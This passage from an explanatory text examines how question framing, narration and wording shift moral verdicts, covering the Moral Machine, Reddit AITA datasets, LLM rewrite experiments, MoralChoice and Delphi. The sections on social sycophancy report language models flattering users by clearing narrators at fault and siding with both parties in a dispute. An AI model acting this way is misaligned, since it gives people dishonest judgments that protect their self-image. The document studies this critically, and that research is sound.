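The absence of carryover is less clear. The participants saw four other pairs before the repeat, and the correction counts any influence of those pairs as error. Clayton and colleagues report that formal tests found no evidence of carryover, but also that the largest p-value across the eight studies was 0.18. If there were no carryover and the tests were independent, the probability that all eight p-values would be 0.18 or less is about one in a million. They may have meant the smallest p-value, which would support their conclusion. The correction also counts it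 as an error when people change their answer because their values don't favor either profile.

### When people can refuse to choose

Every visitor to the Moral Machine answered the same question, knew for certain who would die, and had to pick one group. Randomizing the scenarios can't show whether these fixed features affected the verdicts, because no visitor saw a version without them.

The pictures are a partial exception, because visitors could click a button to read a description of each outcome. Those who did showed larger effects, and Awad and colleagues infer that the effects they report may be too small. That is plausible if some characters were hard to recognize, but visitors chose whether to click, and those who did may already have had stronger views. To separate the two explanations, the website would have had to show the descriptions to a random half of its visitors.

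Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, randomized the response options. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and the United Kingdom about one feature at a time. About half had to choose, for example, between killing men to save women and killing women to save men. The others could also choose to treat the lives of both groups equally. Among those who had to choose, 87.7% saved women. When equal treatment was available, 97.9% chose it.

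At most 2.1% of people therefore wanted the car to favor either gender when they could ask for equal treatment instead. Because participants were randomly assigned to the two formats, at least 85.6% of people (87.7 minus 2.1), sampling error aside, would presumably have saved women in one format and asked for equal treatment in the other.

It is debatable whether this is a framing effect. The third option describes a rule for the car, but doesn't determine who dies when the car has to hit someone. A person can consistently believe that cars should ignore gender and still choose to save the women when that option is unavailable. The forced choice then reveals a real preference, but a learner that programmed cars to follow it would be applying a rule that almost nobody who was offered the third option asked for.

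"Treat equally" is also an appealing phrase that doesn't mention killing. Bigman and Gray therefore reworded the option for another 843 Americans, so that the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the given feature. Most participants still chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and social status (84.7%), so evidently they didn't choose it just because it sounded fair. For legality, however, 53.1% wanted the car to spare people who obey the law. In a third study, 89.9% of 993 people preferred to allow on the road a car that considered only features of the situation, such as the number of lives, over one that also considered personal features.

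Bigman and Gray say that their forced-choice results closely match those of the Moral Machine. The directions match, but the preference for women differs in strength. It was weak in the Moral Machine, where visitors spared women at a rate well below the 75% at which they spared the young. Someone who cares only slightly about gender can still save the women when the question mentions nothing else. In a full scenario, the same person may care more about who is crossing illegally or whether the car has to swerve. The samples also differed, so the format of the questions may not fully explain the gap.

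In their reply, the Moral Machine's creators argued that it is useful to tell policymakers what citizens prefer in these situations. They also pointed out that the website's optional survey had a slider for each of the nine factors, which visitors could leave in the middle to express equal treatment. The sliders avoid the forced choice, but visitors reached them only after making 13 forced choices, and a slider left in the middle could also mean that someone had no opinion.

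Correcting for random error doesn't resolve this disagreement. If 60% of forced choices spare women and people repeat their answer 75% of the time when asked again, the correction raises the share to 64%, further from equal treatment. Adding the third option moves the result toward equal treatment, because it lets people say that gender shouldn't count. A learner who wants to program a car should ask about the rule as well as the victims, and keep the two sets of answers separate.

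## Reddit moral disputes: when the narrator's framing and the facts arrive together

The Moral Machine could separate the effect of a pedestrian's age from the effect of crossing illegally because it combined these features at random. In a real dispute, the person telling the story is often the one whose conduct is in question. People who behaved badly may describe events differently from people who behaved well, which makes it hard to tell whether readers are responding to the conduct or to the description.

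The Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole has produced many verdicts of this kind. A narrator describes a conflict and asks whether they were in the wrong. Other users, who normally hear only the narrator's side, reply with one of five verdicts: the narrator is in the wrong, the other party is, everyone is, no one is, or there isn't enough information. After 18 hours, the forum labels the post with the top comment's verdict.

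Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020) built *SCRUPLES*, a dataset of 32,766 anecdotes with 626,714 judgments, from Reddit posts dated November 2018 to April 2019. Their program identified judgments by searching direct replies to each post for the forum's abbreviations. In a sample of the data, 54.4% of judgments went against the other party, 29.8% went against the narrator, and 2.1% were requests for more information.

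In one anecdote, a salesperson knocks on the narrator's door. The narrator says "Sorry, not interested" before the salesperson can speak, and closes the door. A friend calls this rude, but the narrator feels it saved them both time. All seven judgments in the dataset are that the salesperson was in the wrong. The commenters presumably wrote "not the asshole", which the forum defines as blaming the other party, but the salesperson only knocked. Some of the 54.4% may therefore mean only that the narrator did nothing wrong.

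Lourie and colleagues also tested whether superficial features of style, such as punctuation, could predict the verdicts. A classifier that used these features scored 0.162 on a scale from 0 to 1, while one that ignored the text scored 0.161 and people scored 0.49. This rules out the simplest stylistic cues, but a narrator can slant a story without unusual punctuation.

### Why controlling for tone can remove moral content

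A small causal diagram shows the difficulty:

$$\text{conduct} \to \text{facts reported} \to \text{verdict}$$
$$\text{conduct} \to \text{manner of telling} \to \text{verdict}$$

What people did affects both which facts they can report and how they report them. Someone who feels guilty may apologize, make excuses or leave things out. Readers see only the narrator's text, which mixes the facts with the framing. *Moral Sparks in Social Media Narratives* (2023) points out that an author who is both narrator and character can sway readers with sentences that look objective, for example through the choice of verbs.

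Each case comes in a single wording, chosen by a narrator with an interest in the verdict, so in the basic model the wording effect $a_w$ is confounded with the moral content $m_c$. Collecting more posts doesn't help, because new narrators choose their words in the same way.

Comparing only posts with the same tone can hide how much readers care about conduct, because tone may be their only evidence of it. Suppose that 80 out of 100 narrators who behaved badly sound evasive, compared with 20 out of 100 who behaved well. All of them leave out the decisive facts, so readers judge by tone and blame 70% of the evasive narrators and 20% of the others. Readers then blame 60% of the narrators who behaved badly (0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 20) and 30% of those who behaved well. Among posts with the same tone, they blame both groups equally often, so a learner who controlled for tone would wrongly conclude that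 readers don't care about conduct.

Leaving tone uncontrolled also causes errors. Readers blame 14 of the 20 narrators who behaved well but sound evasive, and the learner would treat that blame as a judgment of what the narrators did.

Tone can also reveal something that people rightly judge. *Classifying Unreliable Narrators with Large Language Models* (2025) includes a post by someone who bought a badly repaired truck and then put off transferring the title while running up tolls, apparently at the seller's expense. The narrator admits to having been "vengefully self righteous" at first. The paper treats this passage as an admission of fault or bias, which is a feature of the narration, but the passage also states the motive. Without it, the delay might have been forgetfulness. Remorse and omissions also give readers relevant evidence. A narrator's regret for shouting at a friend is a reason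 to judge more leniently, and skipping over the crucial hour is a reason for suspicion.

### How narrators present themselves

Giorgi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Author as Character and Narrator*, tried to separate the two paths by sorting features of the text. They used 38,060 posts with at least 500 words and 20 comments, and kept only those whose final label either blamed the narrator (23.5%) or cleared the narrator and blamed the other party (76.5%). Some features described the author as a character, such as age, gender and how much power the verbs gave the author. Others described the author as a narrator, such as pronouns, emotional words and how concrete the language was. They then correlated each feature with the verdict.

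Readers were more likely to blame narrators who were older, male, or described themselves as having little power or control over events. They were less likely to blame narrators who used "I" a lot, which surprised Giorgi and colleagues, who had expected it to seem self-centered. Readers more often blamed narrators who used "we" or words like "think", "but" and "if", and more often cleared those who used concrete and familiar words. Giorgi and colleagues suggest that narrators whom readers blame tend to present the conflict as a matter of perspective and give fewer concrete facts.

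These effects are small. The word categories most strongly associated with blame had an effect of d = 0.22. If the scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen blamed narrator would use more of these words than a randomly chosen cleared narrator only about 56% of the time.

The sorting of features into narrator and character is also doubtful. Giorgi and colleagues count words about family and home as features of the narrator, but these words also show who the conflict is with. They count power as a feature of the character, but it depends on whether the narrator writes "I left the party" or "they made me leave". They admit that the boundary is unclear, and that a narrator's gender could affect the writing as well as the events.

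The word most strongly associated with blame was "edit". People often add to a post after commenters criticize it, so in these cases the edit was a result of the verdict. Lourie and colleagues avoided this problem by recovering the original version of each post from a copy that a bot leaves in the comments and discarding posts that had no such copy.

Even for the other words, a correlation doesn't show whether readers distrust vague narrators or whether people who behaved badly have more reason to be vague. Giorgi and colleagues propose an experiment that could help, which is to change the verbs so that power shifts from one character to another, then ask people to judge the story again.

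### Rewriting the story

An experiment like this separates the effect of the conduct from the effect of how it is told. The researcher changes only the wording of a story and compares the verdicts on the two versions. The conduct is the same in both, so it can't explain any difference in the verdicts.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured the flip rates in an experiment of this kind, using posts from r/AmItheAsshole. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 11 altered versions of each of the 2,939 posts from early 2025. The four judge models, which newer ones have since replaced, gave 129,156 verdicts on altered posts and 35,268 on the originals.

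| | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek V3 | Qwen2.5-72B | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement with itself | 3.9% | 6.2% | 13.4% | 9.8% | 8.3% |
| Surface edits | 7.3% | 7.1% | 8.2% | 7.6% | 7.5% |
| Point-of-view shifts | 17.2% | 22.8% | 27.0% | 30.2% | 24.3% |
| Explanation before verdict | 21.0% | 13.0% | 27.0% | 30.0% | 22.8% |
| Instructions in system prompt | 39.0% | 11.0% | 19.0% | 21.0% | 22.5% |

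Unlike surface edits, point-of-view shifts (the third-person and first-person retellings) flipped far more verdicts than noise could explain. Many of these flips were minor, such as from blaming only the narrator to blaming everyone. Across all the altered posts, 58% of flips changed whether the narrator was to blame. If the same share applies to point-of-view shifts, they changed whether the narrator was to blame in about 14% of cases. Verdicts that had blamed everyone or no one flipped most often, perhaps because some of those cases have no single right verdict.

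The last two rows of the table give results for changes to the procedure instead of the story. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva either asked for the explanation before the verdict or moved the instructions to the system prompt, a separate message that developers use for standing instructions. They report that verdicts under these structured procedures agreed only 67.6% of the time on a sample of 1,200 original and altered posts. Their separate figures for the four models average about 73%, so the exact rate is uncertain. Having a model reason at length before answering hardly helped. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict under all three procedures in 69.2% of cases with extended reasoning and 67.8% without it.

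When the models received the story without instructions to judge it, the share of verdicts blaming the narrator alone fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. The models often gave sympathetic advice instead of a verdict, so another model had to infer the verdict from the advice. That model agreed with human annotators on which of the five categories applied only about half the time, though it did much better at telling whether the narrator was to blame.

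van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the procedure matters more than anything they changed in the stories. However, they tested the procedures on a sample with equal numbers of each verdict, while more than half of the verdicts on the full set blamed the other party, and those were the most stable. Across all four procedures, including the one without instructions, about 80% of the other verdicts changed at least once, compared with 40.5% of those that blamed the other party. The average is about 71% when the four verdicts are equally common but about 58% with the original share of verdicts against the other party. The procedure still matters a great deal, but the comparison exaggerates its advantage over the changes to the stories.

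All these judges were models. The forum's readers never judged the rewritten posts, so the flip rates don't show how much the original votes depended on how the narrator told the story.

### Did the rewrites preserve the content?

The point-of-view result depends on the rewritten posts describing the same conduct as the originals. Two reviewers checked 100 altered posts and agreed that all of them preserved the core conflict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva write that 94% passed all the checks, but in their table, 94% is how often the reviewers agreed on the overall result. One reviewer passed 99% of the posts and the other passed 95%.

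The reviewers were less positive about unintended changes, which one found in 19 posts and the other in 8. They agreed on 75 posts, so only one post can have been flagged by both, about what chance would produce, and 26 were flagged by at least one. Either the reviewers had different ideas of what counts as a change, or such changes are easy to miss. If the 100 posts were spread evenly over the 11 kinds of alteration, only about 18 had a new point of view. The audit is therefore weak evidence that those rewrites were faithful. One published example turns the narrator's "ex" into "their partner". The researchers acknowledge that a new point of view can subtly change how intentional an act seems.

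The evaluation changed too. The models judged the original posts with the forum's own labels, but judged the rewritten ones with a different prompt and labels such as "at fault". This could explain much of the 24.3%. In the published example of a first-person rewrite, the only visible change is that "AITA", the forum's abbreviated question, becomes "Am I at fault". The narrator and the point of view stay the same, yet the flip rate for first-person rewrites was only six points lower than for third-person ones. The forum's insult and "at fault" may mean different things, as "wrong" and "blameworthy" did in the train cases. Isolating the effect of point of view would have required the models to judge the original posts with the new labels as well.

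Changing "I" to "the main person" can change how far a reader should trust a story, even though it adds no events. "She screamed at me" is one party's claim, while "the partner screamed at the main person" sounds like an established fact. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) uses a more careful prompt for its third-person versions. The prompt includes instructions to keep every material fact and add none, and it suggests the phrase "Person A claims" to preserve the source. When the researchers compare the verdicts on the two versions, they count only differences about who was at fault for the act and ignore a friendlier tone or extra advice.

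By contrast, an added admission such as "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" is new evidence, so a learner should treat the versions with and without it as different cases and not average over them. Such admissions flipped 12.1% of verdicts.

Statements of self-justification are harder to classify. In one post, a man tries to talk his girlfriend out of having caffeinated tea because caffeine makes her anxious, and asks whether he was wrong to question her decision. When the rewriting model replaced his question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four judges went from blaming no one to blaming him. The events are the same in both versions, which van Nuenen and Sachdeva describe as factually identical, but a man who wonders whether he has been overbearing has a different attitude from one who is sure he hasn't, and that difference may matter morally. In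 another post, the same kind of edit removed "I felt bad for blowing up", which was evidence of remorse. The edits were meant to help the narrator, but on average they made the models 1.9 percentage points more likely to blame the narrator alone. Some of that increase may be a reasonable response to the missing remorse.

### Letting the other party tell the story

A rewrite can also tell the story from the other party's point of view. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) studied whether language models protect a user's self-image too much. In an early version of the work, eight models cleared the narrator in 42% of the posts where the forum's top comment had blamed the narrator, with rates ranging from 18% to 65% across models. The forum's readers had seen the same one-sided text, so this shows that the models were more lenient than the readers, but not that it mattered who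 told the story.

A later version, *ELEPHANT*, tests this more directly with 11 models by presenting the same conflict from each side. In 48% of cases, the models' answers cleared both the wronged party and the party at fault of wrongdoing. A model that judged only the conduct and found one party at fault would have blamed that party in both versions.

However, a judge who thinks nobody is to blame would also clear both sides. The forum's verdicts suggest that one party was at fault in these conflicts, but the salesperson's case shows that a label can overstate the blame. Third-person versions would help, because a model that still clears both parties when neither is the user is lenient with everyone, while a model that now blames one of them was probably siding with the narrator.

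The quality of the rewrites matters again, because a model produced the second side of each story. Wang (2026), in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, found that 52% of the flipped posts had lost important details. When she used only the faithful ones, the measured rate of siding with both narrators fell by 13 percentage points but remained substantial. Her figures come from a five-week student project, so they are less certain than those from a larger audit would be. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) reuses 1,000 of the pairs to compare models' answers in the chat interface with their answers through the developer interface. Missing details should affect this comparison less, because the models judge the same pairs in both settings, but they could still inflate the rate in each setting.

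Even a faithful rewrite contains only what the first narrator chose to report. The real salesperson might mention that a neighbor had asked him to call, which no such rewrite could include. The second narrator also admits to everything the first one accused them of, which people in real disputes seldom do. The method may therefore underestimate how much a verdict depends on who tells the story.

Cheng and colleagues found that the preference datasets developers use to train models reward this kind of flattery, so a reward model trained on those ratings could learn to treat siding with the user as a moral judgment.

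### What a dataset would need

To separate the effect of the narration from that of the conduct, a learner needs information that doesn't come from the narrator, such as the other party's independently written account. Suppose 30% of readers blame Ann when they read her account of a quarrel with Ben, and 70% blame her when they read his. The average is 50%, so each of them seems to gain 20 percentage points by telling the story. As with counterbalanced question order, averaging removes the narrator's advantage only if it is equal for both narrators. If Ann writes more persuasively or leaves out more than Ben does, 50% is still too favorable to her.

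Two accounts of a dispute would also show which facts are contested. *Classifying Unreliable Narrators with Large Language Models* treats contradiction by another character as a sign of an unreliable narrator, but a contradiction alone doesn't show which of the two is unreliable. The accounts must also come from different people. According to Michet's blog post *The "genre" of too-strange-to-be-true drama stories on Reddit*, some people who invent stories post under several usernames to supply more than one unreliable narrator.

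An independent record, such as saved messages, a recording or a neutral witness's statement, would allow a better test. Researchers could add the facts Ann left out to her account and change nothing else. Suppose 30% of readers blame her when they read the original account, 55% when they read it with the missing facts added, and 60% when they read only a description of the record. The omission would then account for 25 points and her way of telling the story for about 5. The learner should correct the omission, because the missing facts are part of the case, but might reasonably average over different ways of telling the complete story.

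Someone still has to put the record into words, though several people with no stake in the dispute could do this independently, like the research teams who wrote their own materials. But a recording of the quarrel might not show why Ann acted as she did or whether she later regretted it. The learner would still have to rely partly on her own account for that.

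## MoralChoice: averaging verdicts over question forms

A Reddit post gives a learner only one version of a dispute, in the narrator's words. Researchers who question a language model can write every version themselves, give the model each one in a fresh conversation and average the answers. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) did this with 28 models in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, using a survey they called MoralChoice.

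The survey has 1,367 scenarios with two possible actions each. In 687 of them, one action is clearly better. For example, a driver approaching a pedestrian can either slow down or accelerate and hit the pedestrian. GPT-4 drafted these scenarios, and Scherrer and colleagues dropped those that at least two of their three annotators found ambiguous. In the other 680, both actions are open to objection, as when a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks her child to help her die. The researchers wrote 100 of these by hand and had an older OpenAI model produce more in the same style. They didn't ask the annotators whether these scenarios were ambiguous, so that claim rests on the researchers' own judgment.

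They asked about every scenario in three ways. One template labels the actions A and B and asks which the model would do. Another asks the same question but has the model repeat its chosen action word for word. The last asks whether the model prefers one action over the other, yes or no. Each template presents the actions in both orders, which makes six question forms. Scherrer and colleagues collected five answers per form for the clear scenarios and ten for the ambiguous ones, and used a set of rules to match each answer to an action. The probability of an action $a$ is then

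$$P(a) = \sum_z p(z)\,P(a\mid z)$$

where $P(a\mid z)$ is the probability that the model chooses $a$ under question form $z$, and $p(z)$ is the weight of that form. The weights add up to 1, and Scherrer and colleagues gave each form one sixth. They call the result the marginal action likelihood. It is an example of a marginal verdict, the probability of a verdict after averaging over a stated distribution of framings.

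### Uncertainty within a form and disagreement between forms

A marginal verdict of 50% is ambiguous. A model could reach it by choosing each action half the time under every question form, or by always choosing the action that comes first, which is one action in three of the forms and the other action in the remaining three.

Scherrer and colleagues distinguish the two with entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For two actions with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$ it is

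$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

which is 0 when the choice is certain, 1 for an even split and about 0.7 for a split of 80 to 20. With equal weights, the entropy of the marginal verdict has two parts:

$$H(\text{marginal verdict}) = \text{average entropy within each form} + \text{inconsistency between forms}$$

Both models have a marginal entropy of 1. For the first, all of it comes from uncertainty within each form, and for the second, all of it comes from inconsistency. (If the forms have unequal weights, the two parts need the same weights to add up.)

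Small samples make a model look less consistent than it is. If a model is equally likely to choose either action under every form, five answers per form will often split 4 to 1 or 5 to 0 by luck, and the measured inconsistency will average about 0.14 instead of 0. With ten answers per form, it will average about 0.06.

Scherrer and colleagues use lenient cutoffs. They count a model as consistent if its inconsistency is below 0.4 and as certain if its average entropy within question forms is below 0.7. Suppose a model chooses an action 85% of the time when it comes first and 15% when it comes second. Its inconsistency is 0.39 and its entropy within forms is 0.61, so it would count as both consistent and certain, even though its usual choice depends entirely on the order.

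### What the survey found in 2023

Newer models have since replaced all 28, so the results are mostly of historical interest. In the clear scenarios, most models usually chose the commonsense action, but six of the smallest were much less decided. The three from OpenAI were fairly certain under each question form but changed their answers between forms, while the three from Google and the BigScience project were uncertain under every form. The marginal verdicts alone would not have shown this difference.

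In the ambiguous scenarios, most models were undecided, but seven had an average marginal entropy of 0.7. Scherrer and colleagues infer from this that these models had a clear preference in most cases, with splits of about 80 to 20. The average doesn't establish that, because a model that was certain in 30% of the scenarios and evenly split in the rest would have the same average.

Four of the seven (GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Google's PaLM 2) largely agreed, with correlations of at least 0.75. For example, all four strongly favored refusing to help the mother die. Scherrer and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences gave them similar opinions. If so, their agreement is weaker evidence for a verdict than agreement among four independent judges would be.

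The six question forms also cover only a small range of framings. All of them are in English and make the model choose between two actions, whereas people who ask a chatbot for help often get open-ended advice. Scherrer and colleagues told models not to refuse and recorded 50% when a model still gave no usable answer under some form, which makes a refusal look like indecision. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that the form of the question still mattered for the more recent models they tested, a dependence they call "moral scaffolding".

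### Which framings should count, and how much

Scherrer and colleagues leave the weights to the analyst, since nobody knows how a typical user would phrase each question, and they warn that different weights can lead to different conclusions. Suppose 70% of people approve of a policy under one framing and 35% under another. With equal weights, the marginal verdict is 52.5% approval, a narrow majority in favor. With weights of 30% on the first framing and 70% on the second, it is 45.5%, a majority against. Approval falls below 50% when the first framing's weight is less than 3/7, or about 43%.

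A larger sample would not settle this, and the consistency measure wouldn't do much to reveal the problem. With equal weights, the inconsistency is only 0.09, even though the majority switches sides between the two framings.

With equal weights, the average depends on how many wordings of each framing the learner includes, even when nobody's opinion changes. If the learner writes three paraphrases of the second framing and each gets 35%, there are four wordings and the average falls to 43.75%. If the learner instead writes a second version of the first framing, there are three wordings and the average rises to 58.3%.

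MoralChoice has the same problem. Two of its templates ask which action the model would do, and one asks which it prefers. Suppose a model chooses an action 65% of the time under each of the first two templates and 25% under the third. Weighting the templates equally gives 51.7%, but weighting the two questions ("would do" and "prefer") equally gives 45%. It is also doubtful that the two questions measure the same thing, since people sometimes do what they would prefer not to. A learner can group similar wordings and divide the weight between the groups first, but then has to decide how similar two wordings must be to belong together. If wordings are exchangeable, the average is about the same however the learner weights them.

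Weighting by frequency in ordinary speech solves the counting problem, because splitting a wording into two variants also splits its frequency between them. But a common wording may not be fair, since campaigns and companies spend money to make their preferred terms common. People also choose their words partly according to what they think of a case, as McKenzie and colleagues found with half-empty cups, so the frequencies vary from case to case. Suppose two policies both get 70% approval under the first framing and 35% under the second. If people use the first framing 80% of the time for one policy and 20% of the time for the other, the marginal verdicts are 63% and 42%, a 21-point gap that comes entirely from how people talk about the policies.

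A developer who wants to predict how often a deployed system will give each verdict should instead weight each question form by how often users ask it. The developer may be able to estimate these weights from records of past conversations. They are less suitable for deciding which verdict the system ought to give, because users who discover that one wording gets them the answer they want will use it more often, which increases its weight. Also, no user receives the average verdict, because each question is asked in only one wording.

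The people the verdict affects could also choose the weights. This has some appeal when the verdict will decide how an institution treats them. But in the example, anyone who wants the policy approved only has to argue that the first framing deserves at least 43% of the weight. So the group would have to agree on the weights before seeing the results, and even then its members might guess which framing favored them. Somebody would also have to decide who counts as affected and how to word the question about weights.

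A learner can avoid weights by approving the policy only if a majority supports it under every framing. The policy in the example fails because its lowest support is 35%, and adding paraphrases with the same result makes no difference. This worst-case rule makes sense when wrongly allowing something is much worse than wrongly forbidding it. But if a ban also required a majority under every framing, it would fail too, because only 30% disapprove under the first framing. One eccentric wording can also decide the outcome, so it matters even more which framings the learner admits.

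The best method depends on how the learner will use the number. For learning what people value, none of these methods has a strong justification, so it is better to report the results under several sets of weights. If approval is above 50% under every framing, the average will show majority approval whatever the weights.

### Applying new weights to old data

Experiments on voting show that the choice of weights can matter in real data. Their usual measure, the average marginal component effect (AMCE), depends on how often each combination of features appears, just as a marginal verdict depends on the weights of the framings.

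De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai (2022), in *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, reviewed conjoint experiments in political science journals and found that 88% of the articles gave every level of every feature the same probability. Fewer than 4% gave a theoretical reason in the main text for the distribution they used. They then reanalyzed the experiment on political candidates that Ham and colleagues also reanalyzed. With equal weights, being a woman lowered a congressional candidate's chances by only 0.09 percentage points. When they weighted the other features to match those of real Republican legislators, it lowered her chances by 1.98 points, and with the features of Democratic legislators it raised them by 5.69 points.

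The equal weights had produced many unrealistic candidates. Two thirds of the hypothetical Republicans were neutral on abortion or supported abortion rights, compared with 3 of 296 real Republican legislators. The new figures are less certain than they may look, because they come from simulated experiments based on a statistical model of the original answers. Estimates from the original data were in the same direction but had much larger margins of error.

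For presidential candidates, the new weights made little difference, because the effect of gender hardly depended on the candidates' other features. The same reasoning applies to framings. If $v_z$ is the verdict under framing $z$, changing the weights from $p(z)$ to $p^*(z)$ changes the marginal verdict by

$$\sum_z [p^*(z)-p(z)]\,v_z$$

For the example policy, the change is −0.2 × 70 + 0.2 × 35 = −7 points, from 52.5% to 45.5%. New weights can change the ranking of policies only if framing affects some of them more than others, which is the interaction between content and wording in the basic model.

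A learner doesn't need new data to try different weights. De la Cuesta and colleagues use an estimator that gives more weight to answers about profiles that are more common in the target distribution than in the experiment. For framings, the weight of each answer is

$$w = \frac{\text{share of the framing in the target distribution}}{\text{share of the framing in the experiment}}$$

Suppose 1,000 people answer the question about the policy, 500 under each framing. Of these, 350 approve under the first framing and 175 under the second. To get the result for target shares of 30% and 70%, the learner gives the first group's answers a weight of 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 and the second group's a weight of 0.7/0.5 = 1.4. The weighted number of approvals is 350 × 0.6 + 175 × 1.4 = 455 out of 1,000, or 45.5%.

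Weighting reduces precision somewhat. De la Cuesta and colleagues measure the loss with the effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$. It is 862 here, so the weighted result is about as precise as an unweighted one from 862 people. If the first framing's target share were 1%, the effective sample size would fall to about 510. The loss matters less with language models, because the learner can collect more answers. But weighting cannot recover the verdict under a framing that the experiment left out.

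### When only the average has an order

A learner may want the verdicts to yield a ranking of moral violations from worst to least bad, as well as a single percentage. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested whether five models had such a ranking. They used one-sentence descriptions of seven acts, each violating a different moral principle: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty or sanctity. For each of the 21 possible pairs, they asked the model which act was morally worse. They did this for six sets of acts at different levels of severity and presented each pair in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices per model.

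They read the probability of each answer directly from the models, so random variation between runs doesn't explain the differences. To do this, they had to switch off the models' extended reasoning, so the results may not apply to models that reason before they answer.

In 36 of the 60 choice sets, the model's judgments fit a single ranking. Each of the other 24 contained at least one cycle, in which the model judged one act worse than a second, the second worse than a third, and the third worse than the first. Assigning each act a degree of wrongness cannot produce a cycle.

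Reversing the order of the acts changed the ranking, or the cycles that prevented a ranking, in 26 of the 30 comparisons (87%), which covered five models at six levels of severity. This test is strict because it counts any change. At one level, GPT-5.2's two rankings differed only in the order of two neighboring principles. Other changes were much larger. In Grok's ranking at the fourth level, the worst act was a woman swerving to run over a squirrel. When Wasson and colleagues reversed the order, the worst act was a man canceling a blind date as soon as he saw the woman, and the least bad was a morgue employee eating pizza off a corpse.

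Order alone can even produce a perfect ranking. Suppose a researcher arranges the acts in a fixed sequence and always presents the earlier act of each pair first. A model that always chooses the first act will rank the acts in that sequence, and in the opposite sequence when the researcher reverses every pair. Some of the results look somewhat like this. At the fifth level, Llama 4's two rankings would be exact opposites if two neighboring principles changed places, and so would Gemini's.

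Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's 12 choice sets. Four of the five models now had a clear ranking, with violations of physical care as the worst and disloyalty as the least bad, while Llama 4 still had cycles. For three of the four, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the model's separate choice sets. Wasson and colleagues name these three as GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok in the text, but according to their detailed table, GPT-5.2's averaged ranking is the same as its ranking at the fourth level, and the third model should be Gemini. They call the averaged hierarchy an aggregation artifact.

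An invented example with three acts shows how averaging can create an order. The percentages are the probabilities that a model judges the first act of each pair to be worse:

| | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First presentation | 90% | 90% | 40% |
| Second presentation | 40% | 40% | 90% |
| Average | 65% | 65% | 65% |

In the first presentation, the model usually judges A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A. In the second, the cycle runs in the opposite direction. The averaged judgments contain no cycle and rank A worst, then B, then C.

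Averaging can also have the opposite effect: Wasson and colleagues give an example in which two choice sets each have a ranking but their average has a cycle. They also used a test that allows a model to draw on several rankings, choosing one at random each time. If every choice set passes this test, the average must pass too, but the average can pass when none of the sets do. Gemini failed in all 12 choice sets but passed on the average, so passing after averaging is weak evidence that a model has any rankings.

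However, a ranking that appears in no single presentation may still describe something stable about the model. Suppose that, without any order effect, a model would choose the first-named act of each pair in the table 65% of the time. Suppose also that presenting an act first raises its chance of being chosen by 25 percentage points, and presenting it second lowers that chance by 25 points. If the first presentation puts A before B, B before C and C before A, and the second reverses each pair, the result is the table above. Averaging has then removed the order effect, as counterbalancing is supposed to do, and recovered the ranking the model would give without it. "Artifact" may therefore be too strong a term for some of these results.

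One way to find out is to check whether order has a similar effect on every pair. In the table, order always moves the probability 25 points from the average, which suggests a general preference for whichever act comes first. If the size or direction of the effect varied a lot between pairs, a single correction for position would not explain the cycles. Wasson and colleagues have published all 60 sets of probabilities, so other researchers can run this check.

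The average also mixes framing with content, because it pools the six levels of severity as well as the two orders. The acts differ from level to level, so a model could reasonably rank them differently, and Wasson and colleagues accept this. A fairer test of averaging over framings would average the two orders separately at each level.

The pooled ranking may also reflect the choice of acts more than the principles. Averaged over the six levels, human ratings rank the acts in this order, from most to least wrong: physical care, sanctity, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty. Some of these averages are nearly tied. The averaged ranking of GPT-5.2 and Gemini is the same except that emotional care and liberty swap places. The examples of disloyalty were mild, such as a coach's wife sponsoring a bake sale for a rival team, so ranking them last doesn't mean that a model gives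 little weight to loyalty.

### What to report with an average

A learner who publishes a marginal verdict should also publish the verdict under each framing, so that readers can apply their own weights and see whether the majority changes. With only two framings, it is enough to add the weight at which the majority changes, such as the 43% in the policy example. Dividing the entropy into uncertainty within framings and inconsistency between them also helps, but it can't replace the separate verdicts, because an inconsistency of 0.09 was compatible with a reversal.

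For a ranking, the learner should report how many of the separate presentations produce one and how many agree with the average. A stricter check leaves out one question form, estimates the ranking and the effect of position from the others, and predicts the answers under the omitted form. If the predictions are accurate for several forms in turn, the average probably describes a stable pattern in the verdicts. If they are no better than guesses, there is little reason to expect the ranking to hold for a new wording.

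## Delphi and its successors: training models to give paraphrases the same verdict

Instead of averaging a model's verdicts over many wordings, a developer can train the model to give the same verdict under all of them.

Delphi shows why training models to give paraphrases the same verdict seemed worthwhile. The Allen Institute for AI released it in October 2021 as a website where visitors could type in an act and get a verdict such as "it's okay". In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) describe how they trained a language model on 1.7 million human moral judgments, mostly about everyday situations.

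Some of Delphi's verdicts seemed to depend on the choice of words. According to Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us*, the verdict was "bad" for "becoming a robot" but "acceptable" for "becoming a cyborg". This may not be an error, since a cyborg is still partly human. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* gives an example about spending money on Christmas presents for one's children. Delphi's verdict was that $15 is reasonable, $15,000 and $15 million are okay, and $15 billion is wasteful. These descriptions share nearly all their words, but the verdict should change at some point as the amount grows. The complaint is that it changed at a point that seemed to favor the rich.

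Visitors also found it fairly easy to get racist, sexist and even pro-genocidal verdicts. The website added a disclaimer within days, and soon afterwards it required visitors to tick three boxes before asking anything. These measures warned visitors about the verdicts without making the verdicts more consistent.
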